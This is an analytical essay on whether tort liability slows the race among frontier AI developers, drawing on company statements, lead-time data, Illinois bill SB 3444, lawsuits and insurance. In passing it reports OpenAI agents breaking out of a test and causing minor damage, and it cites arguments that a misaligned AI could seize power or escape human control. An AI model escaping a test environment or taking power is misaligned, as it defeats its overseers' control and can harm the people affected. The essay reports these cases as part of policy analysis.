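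CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from the company's conduct that it has a more specific plan, which is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 doubts that Anthropic will have even a month's lead. If CA23 is right, the plan would carry all the risk of racing and provide very little of the safety meant to justify it.

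Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but writes that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. He also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. The three critics disagree about whether Anthropic is pursuing money or safety, but they all think it is still racing.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes the argument about China. He hopes that American caution could change China's pace, which Amodei treats mainly as a limit on that caution. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He and his colleagues would therefore pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate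 an international slowdown. They would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing to China.

In a passage of his second essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also writes that new legislation should not weaken tort law and that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. He adds that complying with AI legislation should not protect them from lawsuits. But he does not think liability alone can ensure safety. He is defending negligence, and courts applying that rule seldom ask whether a company should have been developing its next model so soon. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but insufficient, because "the incentives do not line up".

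### From spending money to causing harm

The remarks about spending do support one part of the objection, that leaders expect a very large prize. Suppose a company spends an extra $200 billion to raise its chance of being first by ten percentage points, and the money brings in nothing else. The spending makes sense only if the prize is worth more than $2,000 billion, the figure used in the running example. If ordinary sales would return half the money whoever won, the prize would need to exceed only $1,000 billion.

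But even if the prize is large, winning it may depend little on cutting safety work. Even with a prize of 2,000, full damages still deter the company in the running example unless haste raises its chance of winning by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Zuckerberg and Pichai were discussing how much to build, and we can't tell from their remarks whether haste matters that much.

Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to Lotz, the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If he is right, even ordinary precautions can noticeably reduce a developer's chance of winning.

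Lifland's group estimates from its model that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continued in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this while AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates don't count lost customers, so Anthropic may have lost real business for a small delay in capabilities.

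Even if Zuckerberg would accept wasting $200 billion to avoid coming second, he might still fear paying the same amount to victims, because a disaster could also lose his company the race. A company that overspends still has its data centres and its reputation, while one that causes a disaster may lose its customers, face prosecution and provoke the government into stopping its work. Someone defending the objection could reply that the two losses are the same size, which has some force for a leader who cares only about the balance sheet.

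The comparison also leaves out a moral difference. Shareholders choose to risk their money on AI, but the people an accident would injure have not chosen to be put at risk. An executive may gamble freely with shareholders' money and still refuse to endanger those people. Zuckerberg's two positions are consistent if he meant that Meta should build as much as it can afford but hold back products until they are safe.

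Leaders who would never knowingly trade lives for a prize may also race because they think their own haste adds little danger. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and Lifland thinks Amodei is too optimistic about how soon anyone will know how to make superintelligent AI safe. Such optimism makes liability a weaker deterrent even if developers don't expect the winner to take all.

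Anthropic publicly attributed its delay to security and alignment, and Meta attributed its delay to safety and security. Neither cited the threat of damages. This fits the view that liability has little influence, but a company that delayed a product for fear of being sued would have good reason not to say so, since a plaintiff could quote the statement in court. Leaders' public statements are therefore a poor guide to how much liability affects them. How their companies respond to lawsuits is probably a better guide.

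## Whether the first developer would gain lasting dominance

Altman's remark about capturing the light cone describes a race in which whoever builds general AI first keeps almost everything. Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart suggests instead that the winner would have only a few months before somebody caught up. Premise 4, that the prize outweighs the damages, is easier to defend if the winner keeps almost everything, but it doesn't strictly depend on that.

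### Four kinds of advantage

"Winning" can mean several things, and they affect liability differently. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) defines a first-mover advantage as a time-limited lead in AI capability, deployment or infrastructure. In a concentrated market, a few companies make most of the sales, while in a monopoly one company makes nearly all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage", defined it as a lead sufficient for "complete world domination".

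A prize can outweigh damages even if it falls far short of world domination. In the running example, the company expects a net loss of only $5 billion from moving fast under full liability, so it will move fast for any prize that adds more than that to its expected gain. Suppose the market has room for four profitable developers, and a place among them is worth $200 billion. If speed raises the company's chance of keeping its place by three percentage points, it adds $6 billion to the expected gain, and the company moves fast to avoid becoming the fifth developer.

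Courts can collect damages even from a monopolist unless its government protects it, so a developer would need a decisive strategic advantage over its own state to defy them. If the United States held such an advantage over other countries, an American developer would still be subject to American courts, but victims abroad might have little hope of collecting.

| Kind of advantage | Could it outweigh full damages? | Could it block a judgment? |
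|---|---|---|
| First-mover advantage | Only if the lead is long or very profitable | No |
| Place in a concentrated market | Yes, if haste protects the place | Only if the government depends on the company |
| Monopoly | Yes | Only if the government depends on the company |
| Decisive strategic advantage held by a country | Yes, if the developer shares in the gains | Mainly against foreign victims |
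| Decisive strategic advantage held by a company | Yes | Yes |

### The case for lasting dominance

The main argument for lasting dominance is that recursive self-improvement could become an intelligence explosion, in which each better system speeds up work on the next and a small lead grows into a large one. Developers already use AI heavily in their research. *Leading AI companies*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. But that figure measures how much the researchers use the agents, and their research may not be speeding up nearly as fast.

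Money could reinforce a lead, because a developer whose models sell well can buy more chips, train better models and attract more investment. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Few newcomers can afford that. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have much less to reinvest.

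Sytsma models how these forces might combine in a contest between two blocs of countries. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in AI quality, AI use and the hardware available to run AI. Better AI encourages wider use, experience from wider use improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Copying and other forces tend to close the gaps. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters, giving the leader a head start of three months to two years.

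In about 20% of the simulations, the two sides tended to return to parity. In 39–62%, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of these cases.

Those shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. The parameter for whether a lead in AI quality feeds its own growth ranges from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. About 62% of the simulations therefore assume an intelligence explosion from the start. Sytsma's counts imply that roughly 78% of those ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about how likely lasting dominance is, but they suggest it depends mainly on whether AI research accelerates itself. Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace any worker and that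 nobody loses control of it.

Even with an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear, which is long enough for many lawsuits to finish. But the gap would be hard to prevent. Sytsma tested measures the follower could take once the leader was five times as rich, such as restricting the leader's access to chips. The strongest measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion but only 12% of cases with one.

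Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) concludes, more cautiously, that once AI and robots can do all work, a country with more than half of world output could eventually grow far larger than the rest of the world combined. A country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would raise its output again. Growth would then accelerate, and the larger economy would grow faster. The United States has only about a quarter of world output, but a lead in AI might take it past half.

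The strongest objection Forethought finds is that followers can copy technology that the leader had to invent. The leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop the copying. It would have to block its own companies from making very profitable sales abroad. Competing AI companies would resist that, and so would citizens who do not want to make democratic allies poorer.

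Lasting dominance would be harder for a single company to achieve. It would first have to monopolise the most advanced AI, then acquire more than half the world's physical capital before a rival caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. In Forethought's example, a company that began with $1 trillion and had nine months would have to double its stock every month. An earlier Forethought estimate put the doubling time soon after the arrival of general AI at about a year. At that rate the company would need more than eight years, even if nobody else built anything. The essay calls the outcome plausible but unlikely, though a later note raises the odds somewhat if AI research has already had a burst of very fast progress. Governments would also have to let one company acquire enough industry to threaten them.

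### How long leads have lasted

Recent leads in AI capability have been short. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place changed hands 17 times after GPT-4 lost it in February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. Companies stay ahead for longer than models do, because the model that takes first place sometimes comes from the company that already held it. On the same index, the lead has passed from one company to another 12 times since GPT-4, according to the website Globaia.

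The margins can also be tiny. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point (ProPakistani, 2026). Epoch AI found that the top score had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. At that rate, one point is less than four weeks of progress. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes an industry whose market leader changes every few months.

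A seven-week lead is a modest prize. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual recurring revenue at over $65 billion. If a seven-week lead doubled such a company's sales while it lasted, and all the extra revenue was profit, the lead would be worth about $8.75 billion. In the running example, moving faster would have to raise the developer's chance of getting that lead by more than 57 percentage points to outweigh full damages. A lead is worth more if customers stay after it ends, and Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, describes models as "fairly sticky".

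Followers are also close behind. Many of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of how far these trail the best closed models, and Epoch AI has similarly compared China with the United States. The size of the gap depends on what the test measures.

| Comparison | Period | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general index | Published October 2025 | About 3 months |
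| Open-weight and closed models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Chinese and American models, general index | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) |

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, suggests that the general index may understate how far the followers are behind. It found that open models trail by 4–6 months on public tests but by 8–10 months on tests whose questions are private. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. Chinese developers have stayed within about a year of the lead, but Epoch AI found that every model to reach the frontier between 2023 and late 2025 was American.

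Trailing developers keep up partly by copying. They can train on a leading model's answers (distillation) or learn from what its developer announces. Forethought notes that OpenAI made systems like o1 easier to build merely by publishing a graph of how o1 improved with more computing power. Spies can also steal a model. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reach level two or three, while stopping the most capable state-backed hackers requires level five.

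Copying puts pressure on prices, because a leader can't charge much extra for work that a free model does nearly as well. In January 2025, Epoch AI described China's DeepSeek-R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that by August 2026 two newer open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

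According to Interconnects, only four substantive providers offer closed models, while many offer open ones. The evidence so far fits a concentrated market with short leads better than a monopoly. This undermines the strongest winner-take-all expectations, but developers may still fear losing their place among the few leading providers.

Turning a lead in AI into power over states would also take time. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report the sceptics' view that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before organisations can use them. A country that kept its nuclear deterrent would be very hard to dominate, and they cite the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligent AI.

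Past leads could be a poor guide to future ones if AI research accelerates sharply. At 14 points a year, a three-month lead equals 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index. If progress became ten times as fast, the same three months would equal 35 points, slightly more than the gap Epoch AI measured between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three years apart. Followers would have to speed up just as much to stay close. The index also ranks mostly models that outsiders can use, so it might not show a lead that a company has with unreleased models.

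### Whether winning would be worth the risk

Even a developer that could win may be better off if nobody races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is in no major actor's interest, not even the likely winner's. They mainly have countries in mind, but much of their reasoning applies to companies. They begin by granting racing advocates' assumptions that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, that it matters a great deal who gets it, and that a rival is racing or likely to.

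The first objection is that racing makes several separate disasters more likely. A misaligned AI might seize power, people might use an obedient AI to seize it, or a country that expected to lose might start a war to stop the winner. Solving the technical problem of alignment would remove only the first danger. Preventing the others would require laws and international agreements, which take more time than a race allows.

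Racing also makes safety research less useful. If development is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are of little value to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first developer would gain lasting dominance. A slight lead may not be enough, and rivals who feared a large one could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. An intelligence explosion might produce a large lead, but it would also make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no developer would have won.

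They illustrate the argument with payoffs for one side in a two-sided race.

| Version of the payoffs | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the added risks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that winning brings dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the last version, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint, but if the rival races, racing is still worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. On these numbers, racing is therefore never worse than restraint, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race regardless. This is the best reply to the argument, and it resembles Tan's model, in which a disaster caused by the rival also harms a developer that waits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race. They note that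 human extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance, which would be a reason not to race even then. That reason would be decisive only if a second racer added enough to the danger.

Their main answer is that no rival is certain to race, and that one side's restraint makes the other's more likely. They intend the payoffs only as a ranking, but the numbers give a rough idea of how much more likely the rival's restraint must become for holding back to be the better choice. If the rival is certain to race when you do, racing yields 1. Holding back yields 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it races, so holding back is better on average if the chance that the rival races anyway is below two in three.

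That may be realistic for two governments. Rendall and colleagues still thought in October 2026 that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The condition is harder to meet for a company with several competitors, because only one of them has to race to spoil the result. If a company has three rivals that decide independently, each must be less than about 31% likely to race for the chance that at least one does to fall below two in three.

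### When evidence can restore deterrence

A developer that wrongly expects lasting dominance can discover its mistake. Anthropic told investors in 2023 that nobody would catch the leaders of 2025 and 2026, but that prediction has so far looked wrong because the lead changed repeatedly in those years. In the running example, if speed adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning, liability for full damages doesn't deter a company that values the prize at $2,000 billion, but it does lead the company to take care once it lowers that estimate to $40 billion.

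Evidence may have to be very strong to have that effect. Suppose the company thinks first place is probably worth nothing but might bring dominance worth $2 trillion. If speed adds the same ten percentage points to its chance of winning, the company moves fast whenever it puts the chance of dominance above 2.5%. A record of short leads is unlikely to convince anyone that the chance is lower than that, especially a developer that expects its next model to start an intelligence explosion. If speed adds only one point, the company moves fast only when it puts the chance of dominance above 25%, so ordinary evidence could be enough to change its decision.

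If the first developer would in fact gain lasting dominance, better information will not restore liability's deterrent effect. Proof that leads were growing and that followers could no longer catch up would give every developer still in the race a stronger reason to hurry.

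## How AI companies respond to lawsuits and legal exposure

In April 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from lawsuits over some of the worst accidents their models could cause. This support is the best behavioural evidence against the view that developers chasing a large prize ignore liability, because a company that did not care about liability would have no reason to seek protection from it.

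### The Illinois liability shield

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Senate Bill 3444 in February 2026. The bill would have shielded developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms". It defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. A critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused in one of two ways. Either the model helped someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it (PPC Land, 2026).

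To qualify for protection from liability, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model. It could redact trade secrets from both, and no independent auditor had to check them. It could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for such models, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. It would have lost the protection only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so a qualifying developer that was merely careless would have owed nothing.

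The threshold would have had the perverse effect of letting a careless developer owe less for a worse accident. If its model broke into computer systems by itself, the developer could owe the full $900 million for $900 million in damage, but would owe nothing for $1.1 billion in damage. The accident in the running example costs $500 billion. If it met the bill's definition, the company would expect to pay nothing and would move fast, unless a court was likely to find its haste reckless.

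*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes law professor Anat Lior, who said the Illinois bill set the bar "very low" because proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for the bill and warned against inconsistent state rules.

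Anthropic would have received the same protection but opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers publish safety plans and held them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. A company that thinks it is safer than its rivals may welcome liability because it expects them to pay more often. Anthropic has required users of its chatbot to be 18 or older, so it would probably have paid less than OpenAI under SB 3261. It also gave up little by opposing SB 3444, since the experts Munis consulted already thought the bill was unlikely to pass.

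OpenAI soon changed its position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes written testimony from May in which Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said some people had mistaken OpenAI's silence on that provision for support. Her explanation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier conduct, because the liability shield was the bill's central provision and Cunningham had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

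Both companies then endorsed SB 315, a revised version of SB 3261 that required outside audits. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. The state instead adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. It requires large AI companies to write plans to reduce risk and have independent audits every year, as ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports.

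The episode poses a problem for the objection because SB 3444 covered only large accidents. Premises 2 and 3 imply that developers should care least about damages for those, since they could not pay them or nobody would collect. But OpenAI could pay far more than the bill's $1 billion threshold, so the shield would have been valuable for accidents with damages between that threshold and the company's total worth.

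A company's support for a bill is still weak evidence that liability would slow the company down, because lobbying is cheap. Suppose a company can spend $1 million to raise a bill's chance of passing by ten percentage points. It will do so if the bill would save it more than $10 million. Liability would make the company in the running example move carefully only if it added more than $15 billion to the expected cost of moving fast, which is 1,500 times as much.

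### Who asked Washington for protection

On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him telling CNBC a week later that the labs had warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world but wanted the government "to give us a liability shield". He said the administration would refuse, and that the labs "can slow down any time they want to".

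It is unclear who asked for such a shield. In the remarks Pringle quotes, Bessent did not say which labs asked for it and cited no document. The 10% figure came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, and was not an official company forecast. None of the three steps in Amodei's September 12 essay was a liability shield.

Bessent may have been repeating a charge David Sacks made just after the essay appeared. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes Sacks telling the labs to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". On this view, a company that wants the government to approve its models also wants a defence against lawsuits.

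Whether regulatory approval protects a company from lawsuits depends on the statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked many state-law claims against its maker, because the statute overrode conflicting state requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over a drug's warning label even though federal regulators had approved it. An approval system for AI could follow either approach.

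Anthropic has asked for more regulation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's proposals to Congress. Under the draft, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), models would be blocked only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In November, Amodei wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits. This contradicts Sacks's charge as applied to Anthropic, although Amodei wrote it after Bessent's refusal, when asking for a shield would have been pointless.

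In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout gives a different list of what AI companies have sought: immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and a federal law that overrides state laws (federal preemption). These requests would affect victims' claims in different ways.

| Form of relief | Would it reduce what a developer owes its victims? |
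|---|---|
| Exemption from antitrust law, so that rivals can agree to slow down | No |
| Federal testing or approval of models | Only if the law makes approval a defence |
| Federal preemption of state AI laws | Only if it also overrides state tort law |
| A shield like the one in SB 3444 | Yes, for the accidents it covers |

Federal preemption matters most here because tort law is mostly state law. The White House asked Congress in March 2026 to preempt state AI laws, as PPC Land notes. An administration that refuses developers a liability shield could still give them a partial one if Congress drafts a preemption law broadly.

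On the evidence so far, OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is a much clearer case of a company backing a liability shield than anything the labs asked for in September. Bessent's refusal did not change developers' exposure to lawsuits, but the White House accord announced on September 29 left the companies to police themselves, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026).

### Changes after lawsuits

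Lawsuits over suicides have preceded clear changes to chatbots. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who died by suicide sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. At about the same time, the company announced new safety features, including a pop-up that directed users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide prevention line. A year later, with more families suing, it said it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. The company had many teenage users, so this meant giving up a large part of its product.

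OpenAI made smaller changes. On August 26, 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old sued it over their son's suicide. Within a week the company promised parental controls, and it introduced them at the end of September. The lawsuit probably influenced the timing, but there were other pressures too. The day before the parents sued, 44 state attorneys general had warned 12 AI companies about child safety. Character.AI likewise cited news reports and questions from regulators when it explained its ban.

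Companies sometimes respond by denying responsibility. A law firm's briefing, Faegre Drinker (2026), describes an official investigation of OpenAI over a 2025 shooting. The investigation later expanded to cover a killing at the University of South Florida. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given only factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged illegal activity.

OpenAI has also supported some new rules, including a California bill on children's use of companion chatbots. In an August 2026 letter to the state's governor, it said the bill built on safety measures the company had long supported (OpenAI, 2026). A developer that has already paid for such measures loses little from a law that makes its rivals pay for them too.

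The parents' complaint against OpenAI also alleged that the company had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to beat Google. Parental controls do not address that allegation, and OpenAI's releases did not visibly slow. The company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 about a month later, shortly after Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google.

Copyright suits have cost far more. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so the company could in theory have owed $75 billion. Three days before the settlement became public, Anthropic had announced that it was raising $13 billion from investors, more than eight times the settlement. A year later, it was spending about $1.5 billion on computing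 and infrastructure every two weeks.

The threat of copyright suits changed how Anthropic obtained its training data. According to the judge's June 2025 ruling, the company became wary of pirated books for legal reasons and began buying printed books and scanning them. The judge held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which requires no permission from the copyright owner, so Anthropic had a legal way to keep training. The settlement required the company to destroy the pirated files but not the models. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, later in the month of the settlement.

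### What insurers cover

Insurance could make legal risk more visible to developers, because an insurer that thinks a model is dangerous can charge more to cover it. But insurers have been reluctant to take on much of this risk. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the damage at which SB 3444's shield would have started to apply, and 0.06% of the accident's cost in the running example.

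The following month, the same newspaper reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for the industry, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

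AI is difficult to insure partly because many businesses use the same few models. Insurers normally rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time. But a fault in a widely used model could lead thousands of customers to make claims in the same week.

Losing insurance does not weaken deterrence for a developer that can pay its own damages, because the developer then bears the whole loss. Insurance exclusions for AI may have more effect on businesses that use it. A hospital whose policy excludes AI errors has a reason to avoid AI, or to insist that the developer cover any losses. Liability may therefore slow the adoption of AI without slowing AI research.

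Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, telling a podcast that the law would be the biggest "rate limiter" on AI's power, because nobody could deploy AI systems unless a person took legal responsibility for them. He was discussing the use of AI at work, though, and a developer could still train a more powerful model before its customers had worked out who would pay for the previous model's mistakes.

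### Product features or the pace of research

The cases so far suggest that liability affects what a chatbot will discuss, who may use it and where its training data comes from, but they give no clear sign that it affects how quickly companies train new models. These are individual cases with no comparison group, so nobody knows how fast OpenAI would have moved if the families had not sued.

One reason to expect a difference is that most people can sue only after a product has injured them. Companies can train a model and use it for their own research for months before outsiders have access to it. The Hugging Face incident was an exception because the harm came from research, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. Bessent said OpenAI's management was responsible, but compensation for such minor damage would have given the company little reason to slow its research.

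Researchers could get better evidence by comparing a company's decisions before and after a sudden change in its legal exposure. They could measure the months between finishing a model and releasing it, the staff time spent on safety tests, and the computing power used to train the next model. If liability affects only products, a ruling that increases exposure should lead to later releases and more safety testing, but no change in the computing power used for training. If liability also slows the race, companies should postpone training runs or do less research on more powerful systems. Researchers would need to compare these companies with developers whose exposure had not changed, because a chip shortage could also delay training.

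Strict product liability rules take effect in Europe on December 9, 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). If American developers respond by releasing models later in Europe than elsewhere, that would show that liability affects release decisions. It would be weak evidence of an effect on research, because a company that delays a European release may not have delayed training. A slowdown in training would be stronger evidence, but hard to attribute to Europe's rules when developers are also under pressure at home to slow down.

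Internal documents could help show whether liability affects AI companies' decisions about training as well as about products. Lawsuits revealed how DuPont compared the cost of controlling pollution with its legal risk, and suits against AI companies may eventually reveal similar calculations. If executives discussed damages when choosing a chatbot's features but not when deciding whether to start a training run, that would be good evidence that liability affects only products. Such documents would be more useful than the legal risks that companies list for investors, because securities law requires companies to disclose important risks whether or not their managers act on them.

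### The fear of too much liability

Some critics have the opposite worry, that lawsuits could stop useful work. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, argues that American innovation has often depended on limits to liability, and gives Covid vaccines, rocket launches and social media as examples. Software makers have mostly avoided tort suits by disclaiming responsibility in their contracts, and by selling something intangible that is hard to blame for physical injuries. Ball thinks AI may end this protection, and that tort liability could bring software's dynamism "to a dramatic halt". (OpenAI later hired Ball as head of strategic futures, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*.)

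Ball expects the main threat to come from courts. Judges, juries and legal scholars built most of America's strict liability system without a vote by any legislature, and they could extend it to AI the same way. Blocking bills in every state would therefore not be enough to protect developers.

In one compromise Ball considers, developers could accept a central regulator in return for immunity or firm limits on their liability. In another, they could earn protection by following industry best practices. A more experimental idea is to let AI systems negotiate contracts between developers and their business customers. Each contract would set out who pays for which losses, and developers who took part would be immune from tort claims. The terms might be more generous for a florist than for a hospital.

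One of Ball's readers objected that contracts do not settle what a careless developer owes to injured people who never signed one. Ball suggests that the contracts could include payments to bystanders. But bystanders would not be part of the negotiation, and both companies negotiating would save money by keeping those payments low.

Liability can deter too much even if courts never make mistakes, because a company pays for all the harm it causes but does not receive all the benefits. In the running example, moving fast gains the company $15 billion and adds $20 billion in expected harm. Suppose it also gives customers $15 billion in benefits beyond what they pay. The total benefit to society is then $30 billion, which exceeds the harm, so the company should move fast. Strict liability makes it move carefully instead, because it would have to pay $20 billion in expected damages for a gain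 of only $15 billion.

In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several American manufacturers out of the market for childhood vaccines, and Congress responded by creating a separate compensation fund. The manufacturers earned little from each dose, so a modest increase in expected damages could make vaccines not worth selling. A leading AI developer that expects much larger profits can absorb damages that would have driven a vaccine maker out of the market. A small company that sells an AI tool to hospitals may be in a position more like the vaccine makers'.

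In the same essay, Ball writes that liability "only weakly incentivizes" companies to guard against catastrophes, because managers tend to put such extreme costs out of their minds. If he is right, liability could discourage hospitals from using a helpful diagnostic tool but have little effect on a race to build more dangerous models.

### Why a company may fear lawsuits and still race

A company can take lawsuits seriously in most of its decisions and still not slow down. Suppose the company in the running example expects to pay only $50 billion after an accident, because its assets are limited and it might escape judgment. Moving fast raises its expected damages from $0.5 billion to $2.5 billion. That $2 billion increase is much less than the $15 billion it gains from speed, so it moves fast.

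The same company would have a strong reason to lobby for a complete liability shield, which would save it $2.5 billion on average. It would also pay $100 million for a safeguard that cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 4%, because this would reduce its expected damages by $500 million. It would therefore lobby against liability, make its product safer and race at full speed, all for the same financial reasons.

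Delay also tends to cost more than a new safety feature. A company with annual revenue of $65 billion, the figure Cloutier and colleagues give for Anthropic, sells about $5.4 billion a month. If postponing a model for a month lost it a tenth of that month's sales, the delay would cost about $540 million, while parental controls might cost a small fraction of that. Companies will therefore change features long before they change their schedules, unless the delay would prevent much more harm than the feature would.

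Weil's example uses a figure of $5 million per death. At that rate, the $15 billion that the company gains from speed would pay for 3,000 wrongful-death awards. The suits against chatbot makers so far involve many fewer deaths. They could have more effect if juries added large punitive awards or if bad publicity drove customers away.

This reading supports the objection's conclusion that liability does not slow the race, but it does not assume a winner-take-all prize, since the company in the example races for an ordinary commercial gain. If developers do not slow down after being sued, that is therefore weak evidence that they expect the winner to take everything. It could equally mean that the expected damages are small or that courts rarely question how fast a company develops its models.

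## Rules meant to restore deterrence

The damages a company expects to pay can be small compared with what it gains from speed, so reformers have looked for rules that would make damages harder to escape or winning less valuable. To slow the company in the running example, a rule must make rushing cost it more than $15 billion on average. If rushing also raises its chance of winning a $2 trillion prize by ten percentage points, that threshold rises to $215 billion. Ordinary damages, paid in full, come to $20 billion, which is enough to exceed the first threshold but not the second.

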